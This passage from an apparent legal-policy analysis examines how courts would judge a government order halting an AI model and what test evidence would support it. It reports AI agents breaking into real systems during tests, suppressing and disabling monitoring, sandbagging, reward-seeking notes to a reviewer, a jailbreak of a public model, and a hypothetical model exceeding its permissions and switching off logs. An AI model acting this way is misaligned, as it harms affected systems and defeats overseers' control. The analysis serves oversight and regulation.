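The last reply is that a model's belief that it is being tested can also make it look worse. In the four break-ins, testers had told Claude that everything was simulated, and it may have attacked real systems because it still believed them. A developer could fairly argue that what a model does when it thinks it is playing a game doesn't show what it would do to real people. But if that is right, the company's model can cause real damage whenever it mistakes the real world for a test.

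### Artificial scenarios and hidden abilities

Many tests put models in situations that would rarely arise. In the blackmail scenario, the model faced a threat, had a secret it could use as leverage, and had very few other options. The 2026 hacking exercises removed safeguards that ordinary customers cannot remove. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to confirm that each challenge can be solved, because agents facing an impossible task often look for workarounds.

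A developer would argue that such results only show what a model does in a situation designed to make it fail. This is a reasonable objection to using a test's failure rate as a forecast, but a weaker one to the test itself, because companies run their models so many times that even rare situations will arise. A situation that comes up once in 100,000 runs will come up about ten times in a million. In 2026, impossible tasks, missing safeguards and set-up mistakes all occurred without anyone staging them.

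Evaluations can also underestimate what a model can do. Testers may use a poor prompt or give the model too little time. A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI studied this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025). One team secretly trained some models to hide their abilities, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones. But a little extra training on the task, with just one correct demonstration, consistently brought out the hidden ability.

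That technique is a good reply where evaluators can use it, which is a reason to give them enough access to retrain the model. It has not ended the worry, because the researchers already knew about the hidden abilities in the game and could demonstrate them. Testers may be unable to demonstrate a skill that none of them has thought of or that exceeds their own abilities. Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations that the company's models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and that abilities could change suddenly with scale.

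### Evidence that the developer controls

An outside evaluator usually sees only what the developer chooses to show. OpenAI set the scope of the Hugging Face inquiry, so the investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the break-in. Nearly all their data came from one week, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that the major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. The investigators also relied on AI agents to read the transcripts. These agents repeatedly left out evidence and overstated their confidence, and they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the incident.

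A company also gets to describe an incident first. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic wrote that its break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company had changed its position by the end of August and was describing the incidents as alignment failures as well as security failures. An agency that relied on the letter would have recorded the wrong explanation.

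The main reply is to give evaluators better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's, and that evaluators should hold no shares in the company. This is an improvement on reading a finished report, but it helps the evaluator more than it helps everyone else. In the first assessment under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping its competitors.

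Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the Hugging Face investigation for METR, thinks outsiders should not have to trust an evaluator's judgment. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she says evaluators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own view. She also argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most of the claims are too vague to prove or disprove and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control.

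The lack of a recognised standard is a problem for both sides of a lawsuit, since the developer cannot show that its model has passed one and the government cannot show that it has failed. Secrecy is easier to deal with, since an agency with legal power to demand the files would not depend on the company's goodwill.

### Results that expire

Each evaluation result describes one model at one time. METR collected the data for its four-company study in February and March, and some of those companies had stronger models before the summer. Even if it was correct when the data was collected, the study's finding that agents could not make a rogue deployment robust may have been out of date by the time lawyers first read it.

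A tendency can change even faster than an ability. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer during training, apparently to get a better score. Anthropic discarded three days of training and went back to an earlier version without the habit. Tests of Mythos Preview before and after those three days would have given different results, because only the later version had the habit.

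Developers answer that they test repeatedly. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and a system card with each new release, and developers can run automated tests on many versions of a model during training. Old results are most useful for showing a trend. If three successive models had each come closer to copying themselves out of a secure environment, it would be legitimate to worry about an untested fourth, and running the same test on it would be the quickest way to settle the question.

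## The record and reasons a halt would need

A court judges a halt on the evidence officials had when they ordered it and on the reasons they gave at the time. An agency can therefore lose because it didn't gather enough evidence or explain its reasons well enough before ordering the halt. Judges have blocked halts in oil drilling and offshore wind because officials had not connected their evidence to the activities they stopped.

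### Reasons that fit, given at the time

In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court reviewed regulators' decision to withdraw a requirement that carmakers fit either airbags or automatic seat belts. The regulators explained that manufacturers planned to use belts in almost every car, and that people could detach most of those belts. All nine justices agreed that even if this was true, it was no reason to give up on airbags, and that the regulators had not considered requiring airbags alone.

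The Court also said it would uphold a decision "of less than ideal clarity" if a judge could reasonably follow the agency's reasoning. That helps officials who have to write an order overnight, but they still have to show some reasoning.

*Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery* (1943) concerns reasons offered only after an agency has made its decision. Managers of a utility company had bought its shares while the commission was considering the company's reorganisation. The commission denied them the benefit of those purchases, citing rules that judges had developed for trustees. The Supreme Court found that those rules did not support the decision. The commission's lawyers offered a better reason, the commission's own experience with reorganisations, but the Court refused to consider it because the commission had not relied on that experience when making the decision.

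The commission then reissued the same order for the better reason, and the Court upheld it in 1947. A developer that defeats a badly reasoned halt could likewise face a new one within days, especially if the agency ran more tests during the lawsuit.

*Ohio v. EPA* (2024) concerned a pollution plan for 23 states. EPA had chosen the controls by comparing their costs and benefits across all 23 states. Commenters on the draft warned that some states might drop out. EPA replied that the plan could continue in the remaining states, but did not explain why the same controls would still make sense there. Lower courts then blocked EPA from applying the plan in 12 states, which produced most of the pollution the plan was meant to cut. The Supreme Court suspended the plan by five votes to four because EPA had not properly answered the objection.

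Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in dissent, thought EPA's method probably did not depend on the number of states. If she was right, EPA lost because it left out a short explanation. An emergency halt has no public comment period, so most of the objections that matter will come from the developer, in a telephone call or a hurried letter. Officials should write down the serious ones and answer them in the halt order.

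### One accident and 33 rigs

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and starting an enormous oil spill. On 28 May Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended new deepwater drilling for six months, which also stopped 33 rigs that already had permits. Companies that supplied ships and services to the industry sued.

Judge Martin Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana blocked the federal moratorium on deepwater drilling on 22 June 2010, in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*. He objected mainly that the government had not explained in the record why rigs other than the Deepwater Horizon were dangerous. "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" he asked. Most of the 33 rigs had passed an inspection after the Deepwater Horizon explosion. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar also had not considered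 suspending each rig only until it met the new safety rules.

The department made several avoidable mistakes too:

- Its report discussed the difficulty of drilling in more than 1,000 feet of water, but the moratorium started at 500 feet.
- The report's summary claimed that seven outside experts had peer-reviewed its recommendations. Officials had added the blanket moratorium after that review, and eight experts publicly disagreed with it.
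- Officials did not estimate how long the safety improvements would take, so nobody could tell why the moratorium had to last six months.

An AI agency could easily repeat the mistake of misrepresenting experts. METR called Anthropic's August risk report inadequate but agreed that the risk was low. An official who justified a halt by citing only METR's criticism would mislead the court in much the same way.

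Feldman probably dismissed one piece of evidence too quickly. A study of the devices that cut through a pipe to stop a blowout found that those on three of six rigs had failed at a particular pressure. The sample is tiny, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 12 to 88 percent. But even a 12 percent failure rate would be alarming in emergency equipment and a reason to worry about rigs other than Deepwater Horizon. A later study found failures in 7.5 percent of 214 pipe samples. Salazar would have had a much better case if he had explained which rigs used similar devices.

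David Guest, a lawyer for the environmental group Earthjustice, answered the airplane comparison in the group's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*. He said that if a 747 crashed, the government could reasonably ground the fleet until it knew why. That argument is good for aircraft that share a design but weaker for rigs that different companies had equipped and operated. If one copy of an AI model escaped, a court should readily accept a pause on the other copies, but a pause on a rival company's model would raise the same problem as the German reactor orders.

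The decision is not a strong precedent. An appeals panel refused to reinstate the moratorium, but Salazar replaced it on 12 July with a second one of the same length. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit then dismissed the government's appeal as moot in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (2010), without deciding whether the first moratorium was lawful. In dissent, Judge James Dennis called the second moratorium "almost identical" and said it relied largely on the same record. Most of the drilling did not resume even though the companies had won in court.

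### Wind farms and secret radar evidence

In August 2025, the Interior Department's Bureau of Ocean Energy Management ordered the Revolution Wind project off Rhode Island to stop work. It cited national security, and its argument centred on electromagnetic emissions from a cable, according to E&E News' *Judge reverses Trump order halting Revolution Wind*. Judge Royce Lamberth blocked the order in September.

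On 22 December the bureau tried again, suspending five wind farms under construction for 90 days. The Pentagon had given it a classified assessment, and the public explanation was that wind farms interfere with radar. The five orders were short and nearly identical, according to *Five for Five* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. Four judges in three courts blocked all five orders between 12 January and 2 February.

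| Project | Share built | Judge | A point the judge made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolution Wind | 87% | Lamberth | No evidence of an emergency |
| Empire Wind | 60% | Nichols | The developer would probably win and faced irreparable harm |
| Coastal Virginia | Almost 70% | Walker | Inconsistencies between the secret and public evidence |
| Vineyard Wind 1 | 95% | Murphy | "Irrational" to stop construction but let turbines run |
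| Sunrise Wind | 45% | Lamberth | Losing specialised ships would cause irreparable harm |

The judges ruled against the government even though it asked for almost complete deference on security. They did not need to understand radar to see that the orders did not match the danger. The Pentagon was worried about turning blades, but the bureau stopped construction and let 44 finished turbines at Vineyard Wind keep operating.

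A government lawyer told Lamberth that it would be easier to deal with the problem before the wind farm was complete. "I don't understand that reason," Lamberth replied, according to The New Bedford Light's *Federal judge allows Revolution Wind to resume construction off R.I. coast*. An AI agency could sensibly make a similar argument, that developers should fix a model before they release it. But here an Interior official had told the court that the bureau knew of no measures that would solve the problem, so waiting for one made little sense.

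Delay also weakened the government's case. A senior official at the bureau had reviewed the classified material on 26 November, almost four weeks before the orders. Revolution Wind had also agreed with the Pentagon in 2024 to pay for radar upgrades and to stop its turbines whenever the military's air defence command asked. An AI developer with a similar agreement to switch off a model on request would have a strong argument that a halt was unnecessary, if the shutdown mechanism worked.

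The courts were able to review the government's evidence even though it was classified. The government gave it to the judges but not to Revolution Wind, although some of the company's experts had once held security clearances. Lamberth read it and found no emergency. The National Law Review's *Court Lifts Stop-Work Orders for Three Paused Offshore Wind Projects* (2026) reported that Judge Jamar Walker likewise saw no imminent security risk in the evidence about the Virginia project.

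Most of the judges relied on gaps in the explanation. Unlike Judge Lin in the Pentagon case, they did not accuse officials of hiding their real motive. Lamberth came closest, saying the reason "may be pretextual" after Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had criticised wind power on unrelated grounds.

The government did not appeal Lamberth's September ruling, and by spring it had let the deadlines to appeal the five later rulings pass. Tony Irish, a former Interior Department lawyer, told Grist that he would have been very surprised by this if the security concern had been genuine. Another possible reason is that a Democratic senator had refused to resume talks on a permitting bill unless the department dropped the fight.

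All five rulings for the developers were preliminary, and the judges did not decide whether the bureau could lawfully suspend a project if it gave a detailed, site-specific explanation. E&E News' *Permitting talks live on as DOJ declines to appeal ruling* reported that the Justice Department was still asking for more time to produce the administrative record about two months after Lamberth's January ruling. In October 2026 the government asked the court to return Revolution Wind's original approval for reconsideration, according to WindAction's *Trump Administration asks court to let it re-evaluate Revolution Wind's COP*.

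The wind companies also had two advantages that an AI developer might lack. They could use ordinary review under the 1946 act, which a company fighting an export order can't do. And the government had approved their projects after years of study, so it had to explain why it had changed its position. AI models usually have no such approval, although a developer could make a similar argument if official testers had examined its model before release and raised no objection.

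### Asking a judge to order the halt

The oil and wind companies asked judges to lift a government order. A state attorney general or a private plaintiff might instead ask a judge to stop a model that no agency has halted. The judge would not defer to the plaintiff, who would usually have to prove that its account of the facts was more likely than not true. However, the plaintiff could question witnesses and demand the developer's internal documents.

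In a federal court, the plaintiff's experts would also have to satisfy *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). In that case, two families claimed that a morning sickness drug had caused their children's birth defects. Their experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and an unpublished reanalysis of earlier human studies. The Supreme Court told trial judges to check that an expert's method is reliable and relevant to the dispute. It suggested questions such as whether the method has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, and whether the field accepts it. When the case returned to the Ninth Circuit, that court excluded the families' expert evidence.

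In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court said a judge may reject an expert's opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data. Someone who had run 400 tests on an AI model could probably testify about the results, but might not be allowed to tell a jury that the model would cause a catastrophe, because no data connect the tests to that event. A survey in which researchers guess the chance of disaster would be even weaker evidence, because nobody can check how often such guesses are right.

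An agency does not have to meet the *Daubert* test before it issues an order. It may rely on incomplete science if it explains why, so the same test report could be enough to support an agency's halt but not enough to win a lawsuit seeking one.

California's suit against OpenAI is the most important example so far of a state asking a judge to control how a company develops AI. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, which he claims makes the company a "public nuisance" under state law. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Boone does not mention a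 request to take a model offline.

The state has an easier task than a plaintiff who fears a catastrophe that has never been observed, because the break-in happened. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bonta described it as one of "80 known incidents". Those facts could support an order to isolate test systems properly. To stop a model altogether, the state would need to show that better isolation and monitoring would not be enough.

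Bonta sued in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court that *Daubert* does not bind, but California has its own rule against speculative expert testimony. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), the state's supreme court excluded an expert who predicted that a small dental implant company would have become a world leader and earned huge profits. A prediction that an AI model will escape could meet the same objection if the expert can't explain each step.

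OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This may be a reasonable complaint about fairness. But in a case like *Hornbeck*, if the government had halted several companies' models after one company's accident, its lawyers could cite OpenAI's statement as evidence that the fault was shared.

Bonta relies partly on OpenAI's own publications. In October the company reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Developers' safety documents have become common evidence in lawsuits. Business Law Today's *Show Me Your System Cards* describes a case over a teenager's suicide in which both sides rely on OpenAI's system documentation. The parents use it to show that the company knew of the danger, while the company uses it to show that it had tested for that danger.

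This gives developers a reason to test less or write less down. A court could reduce that incentive by counting a missing test against a developer and giving credit to developers that find and fix faults.

### What a judge would ask about the tests

A judge reviewing a halt would not apply *Daubert*, but an agency that can answer the *Daubert* questions will find it easier to explain its decision.

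| Evidence | What it supports | Can others repeat it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | The model has a dangerous skill | Usually, with similar access | Having a skill does not mean the model will use it |
| Propensity evaluation | The model tends to misbehave | Often, though wording can change the result | The model may recognise the test |
| Real incident | The behaviour occurs outside a staged test | No, but others can reread the logs | The circumstances may have been unusual |
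| Developer's system card | The developer knew of a fault | Seldom without the developer's help | The developer chose what to test and publish |
| Outside review | Whether the developer's argument holds up | Only with access to the same files | The reviewer may depend on the developer for information |
| Expert forecast | Informed people are worried | No | Nobody knows its error rate |

**Relevance** matters most, because even a strong result is useless if it concerns a harm the statute does not cover. A test of whether a model gives rude answers does not help an agency that must find a risk of mass casualties. The test should also use the version of the model the agency wants to halt, with the safeguards in place for customers. Business Law Today warns that system cards often report results for the model without the other layers of protection around it.

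Reproducing test results takes less time for AI than for most other technologies. Repeating a rat study takes months, but an agency can often rerun a set of AI tests in a day or two. If it had time to rerun them and did not, a judge could fairly ask why. Ideally, a second team would write its own version of the test, since an exact copy would repeat any mistake in the design.

Courts don't require independent testing, so an agency may use its own testers or the developer's results. A developer's report of a fault in its own model is especially believable because the company has a financial reason to deny it. A developer's claim that its model is safe deserves more checking, as does a competitor's report of a fault.

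Evaluators often use another AI model to read thousands of transcripts and count violations, so **known error** includes that model's mistakes. The agency can measure those mistakes by having people reread a sample of the transcripts.

Comparison with other models shows whether the danger is specific to the model the agency wants to halt, but small differences can mislead. GPT-5.5 scored lower than the preceding model at refusing harmful requests that included an image, in all four categories tested. OpenAI described the differences as minor and not statistically significant. An agency that called GPT-5.5 more dangerous on that evidence would have to address the possibility that the differences arose by chance.

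The last item in the file is the **developer's reply**. Officials do not have to accept it, but the file will look incomplete if it contains the accusation without the reply.

### How the jailbreak report would have done

Under ordinary review, the Amazon report behind the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have been weak evidence on several of these questions.

The jailbreak report was relevant to cyberattacks, but it did not explain the order's scope. The order restricted only foreigners, though an American can use a jailbreak just as easily. The order also covered Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards was little evidence of danger from Mythos 5's selected partners. A judge might compare this to stopping construction of wind turbines because of a danger from finished ones.

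The technique seems to have been reproducible, because Anthropic examined it and trained a classifier against it. Amazon's independence is harder to assess. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had little reason to exaggerate a flaw, but it also sells its own AI models.

Neither side published an error rate for the jailbreak, such as how many attempts it took to get working code. Anthropic published one for its fix, which blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time. If exactly 1 percent of attempts got through and each was independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. That would be worrying if the output were dangerous, though Anthropic could notice the repeated attempts and close the account.

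The government's case was weakest on how Fable 5 compared with other public models. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws, and according to Rozenshtein, one of them was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale. Officials could have answered with a test showing that the jailbroken Fable 5 produced a working attack and that the other public models, given the same time and tools, did not. That result would make David Sacks's description of a "cyber weapon" much more persuasive.

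Anthropic had only 90 minutes to comply, so it had little chance to add a reply to the record. The government may have kept better evidence secret, but after the wind cases it would need to show that evidence to the judge.

### An invented order

Suppose the Commerce Department has the emergency power in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Its testers give a new model 400 maintenance jobs on a simulated company network and tell it not to change anyone's access rights. In 12 runs, the model gives itself wider access anyway and finishes the job. An older model from the same developer does the same 400 jobs without violating that instruction.

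#### What the numbers prove

The new model broke the instruction in 3 percent of runs, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.7 to 5.2 percent. Chance is a poor explanation for the difference between the models. If both were equally likely to disobey, the probability that all 12 violations in the 800 runs would come from the new model is about 1 in 4,500. Even if the department had made 20 such comparisons and reported only the most striking, the chance of finding one this lopsided would be about 1 in 220. The department would still have to put the other 19 comparisons in the file, because the court reviews the whole record.

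The older model's clean result also helps check the grader. The grader raised no false alarms in 400 runs, so by the rule of three its false alarm rate is probably below 0.75 percent, which would account for at most about three of the 12 violations. This assumes the grader judges both models equally well. Officials should read all 12 cases, since there are so few.

Suppose customers give the model 50,000 similar jobs a day. At the same rate, it would exceed its permissions about 1,500 times a day, or between 850 and 2,600 times using the confidence interval. A judge could easily find that this was a real problem outside the laboratory, as long as the test jobs resembled the customers' jobs.

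#### The missing inference

The statute requires an imminent catastrophic risk. A model that takes extra permissions to finish a job has ignored an instruction, but it has not necessarily escaped anyone's control. The testers saw every violation in the logs, and nothing suggests the model would have resisted being switched off. The department still has to explain how this behaviour could lead to deaths or damage on the scale the bill requires.

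The department could try to show with another test how the model's disobedience could lead to disaster. Suppose some customers run hospitals and power companies, and testers build a copy of such a network. If the model's extra access lets it shut down safety equipment while finishing an ordinary job, the department can point to a specific way a disaster could happen. Without a result like that, it has good evidence that the model is misaligned but very little that a catastrophe would follow.

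The developer might answer that the model has already worked for a month without causing a disaster. At 50,000 jobs a day, that is about 1.5 million jobs. By the rule of three, the risk could still plausibly be as high as one disaster in 500,000 jobs, or one every ten days. A month without a disaster can't rule out a danger that would normally take longer than a month to appear.

#### A 60-day limit and an indefinite ban

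The department drafts two possible orders. The first would last 60 days and require a person to approve every change the model makes to access rights on a customer's network. Customers could use the model freely for everything else. The second would ban all use until the developer proved the model safe.

If the record contains only the 400 test runs, both orders should probably fail, because the July bill required a finding of catastrophic risk for both restrictions and suspensions. A 60-day order would also have to be final, since provisional orders expired after 45 days. Under a statute that covered serious risks to computer security, the tests alone would probably be enough to uphold the restriction.

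Once the department adds the hospital test, the limit has a good chance of being upheld under the bill as well, because it covers only the use that officials tested. The 60 days would give them time to repeat the tests with customers' ordinary safeguards and with rival models. The developer could object that human approval makes the product slower and less attractive, but a judge would probably accept that drawback.

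The ban would still be vulnerable in court. A test on a company network does not justify stopping a novelist from using the model to check spelling. The department would also have to explain why the 60-day limit, an obvious alternative already available to it, was inadequate. The lack of an end date is another problem. In December 2025 a federal court struck down an indefinite pause on approvals for wind energy, and the government dropped its appeal the following June, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Court Vacates Wind Energy Authorization Pause*. That pause had even less reasoning behind it, but a judge would be equally suspicious of a ban that depended on the developer proving a negative.

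#### Facts that would change the result

| Changed fact | Effect |
|---|---|
| The older model had only 40 runs | The comparison is weak. A model with a 3 percent violation rate would get through 40 runs without one about 30 percent of the time. |
| All 12 violations came from one of 20 tasks, each run 20 times | The model has a narrow fault that appears in 60 percent of attempts at that task. A limit on that task may be enough. |
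| The job was impossible without wider access | The model may have had to choose between two instructions. The department's case is much weaker. |
| The model also switched off the logs in five of the 12 runs | The department has evidence that the model evades supervision, which supports a wider pause. |
| With customers' safeguards on, the model had no violations in 400 runs | The rate in ordinary use is probably below 0.75 percent. The department must explain why it relied on the other test. |
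| A rival's model also scored 3 percent and stayed on sale | The department must explain the difference in treatment. |
| The developer offered human approval and officials ignored the offer | The department will probably lose, even if the danger is real. |
| The developer plans to publish the weights next week | A limit on one use can't bind people who download the model. An order against publication becomes easier to defend. |

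Evidence that the model interfered with its logs would probably make the most difference to a court. It would show that the model hides what it has done when it oversteps, so the developer could no longer rely on its monitoring to catch the next violation. Testers would need to rule out an innocent explanation, such as a job that required the model to restart the logging system.

A second laboratory might repeat the 400 runs and find only two violations, a rate of 0.5 percent with an interval of about 0.1 to 1.8 percent. The two laboratories' intervals barely overlap, so they probably tested somewhat different things. The department could still rely on the higher figure if it explained why that test was closer to real use, and a judge would normally defer to a sensible explanation. If the department's reasons left out the second result, that omission would be the developer's best argument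 against the halt.

Under *Chenery*, if the department lost the case over the ban, it could still issue the 60-day limit immediately, using the same test results and giving the reasons it had left out the first time.
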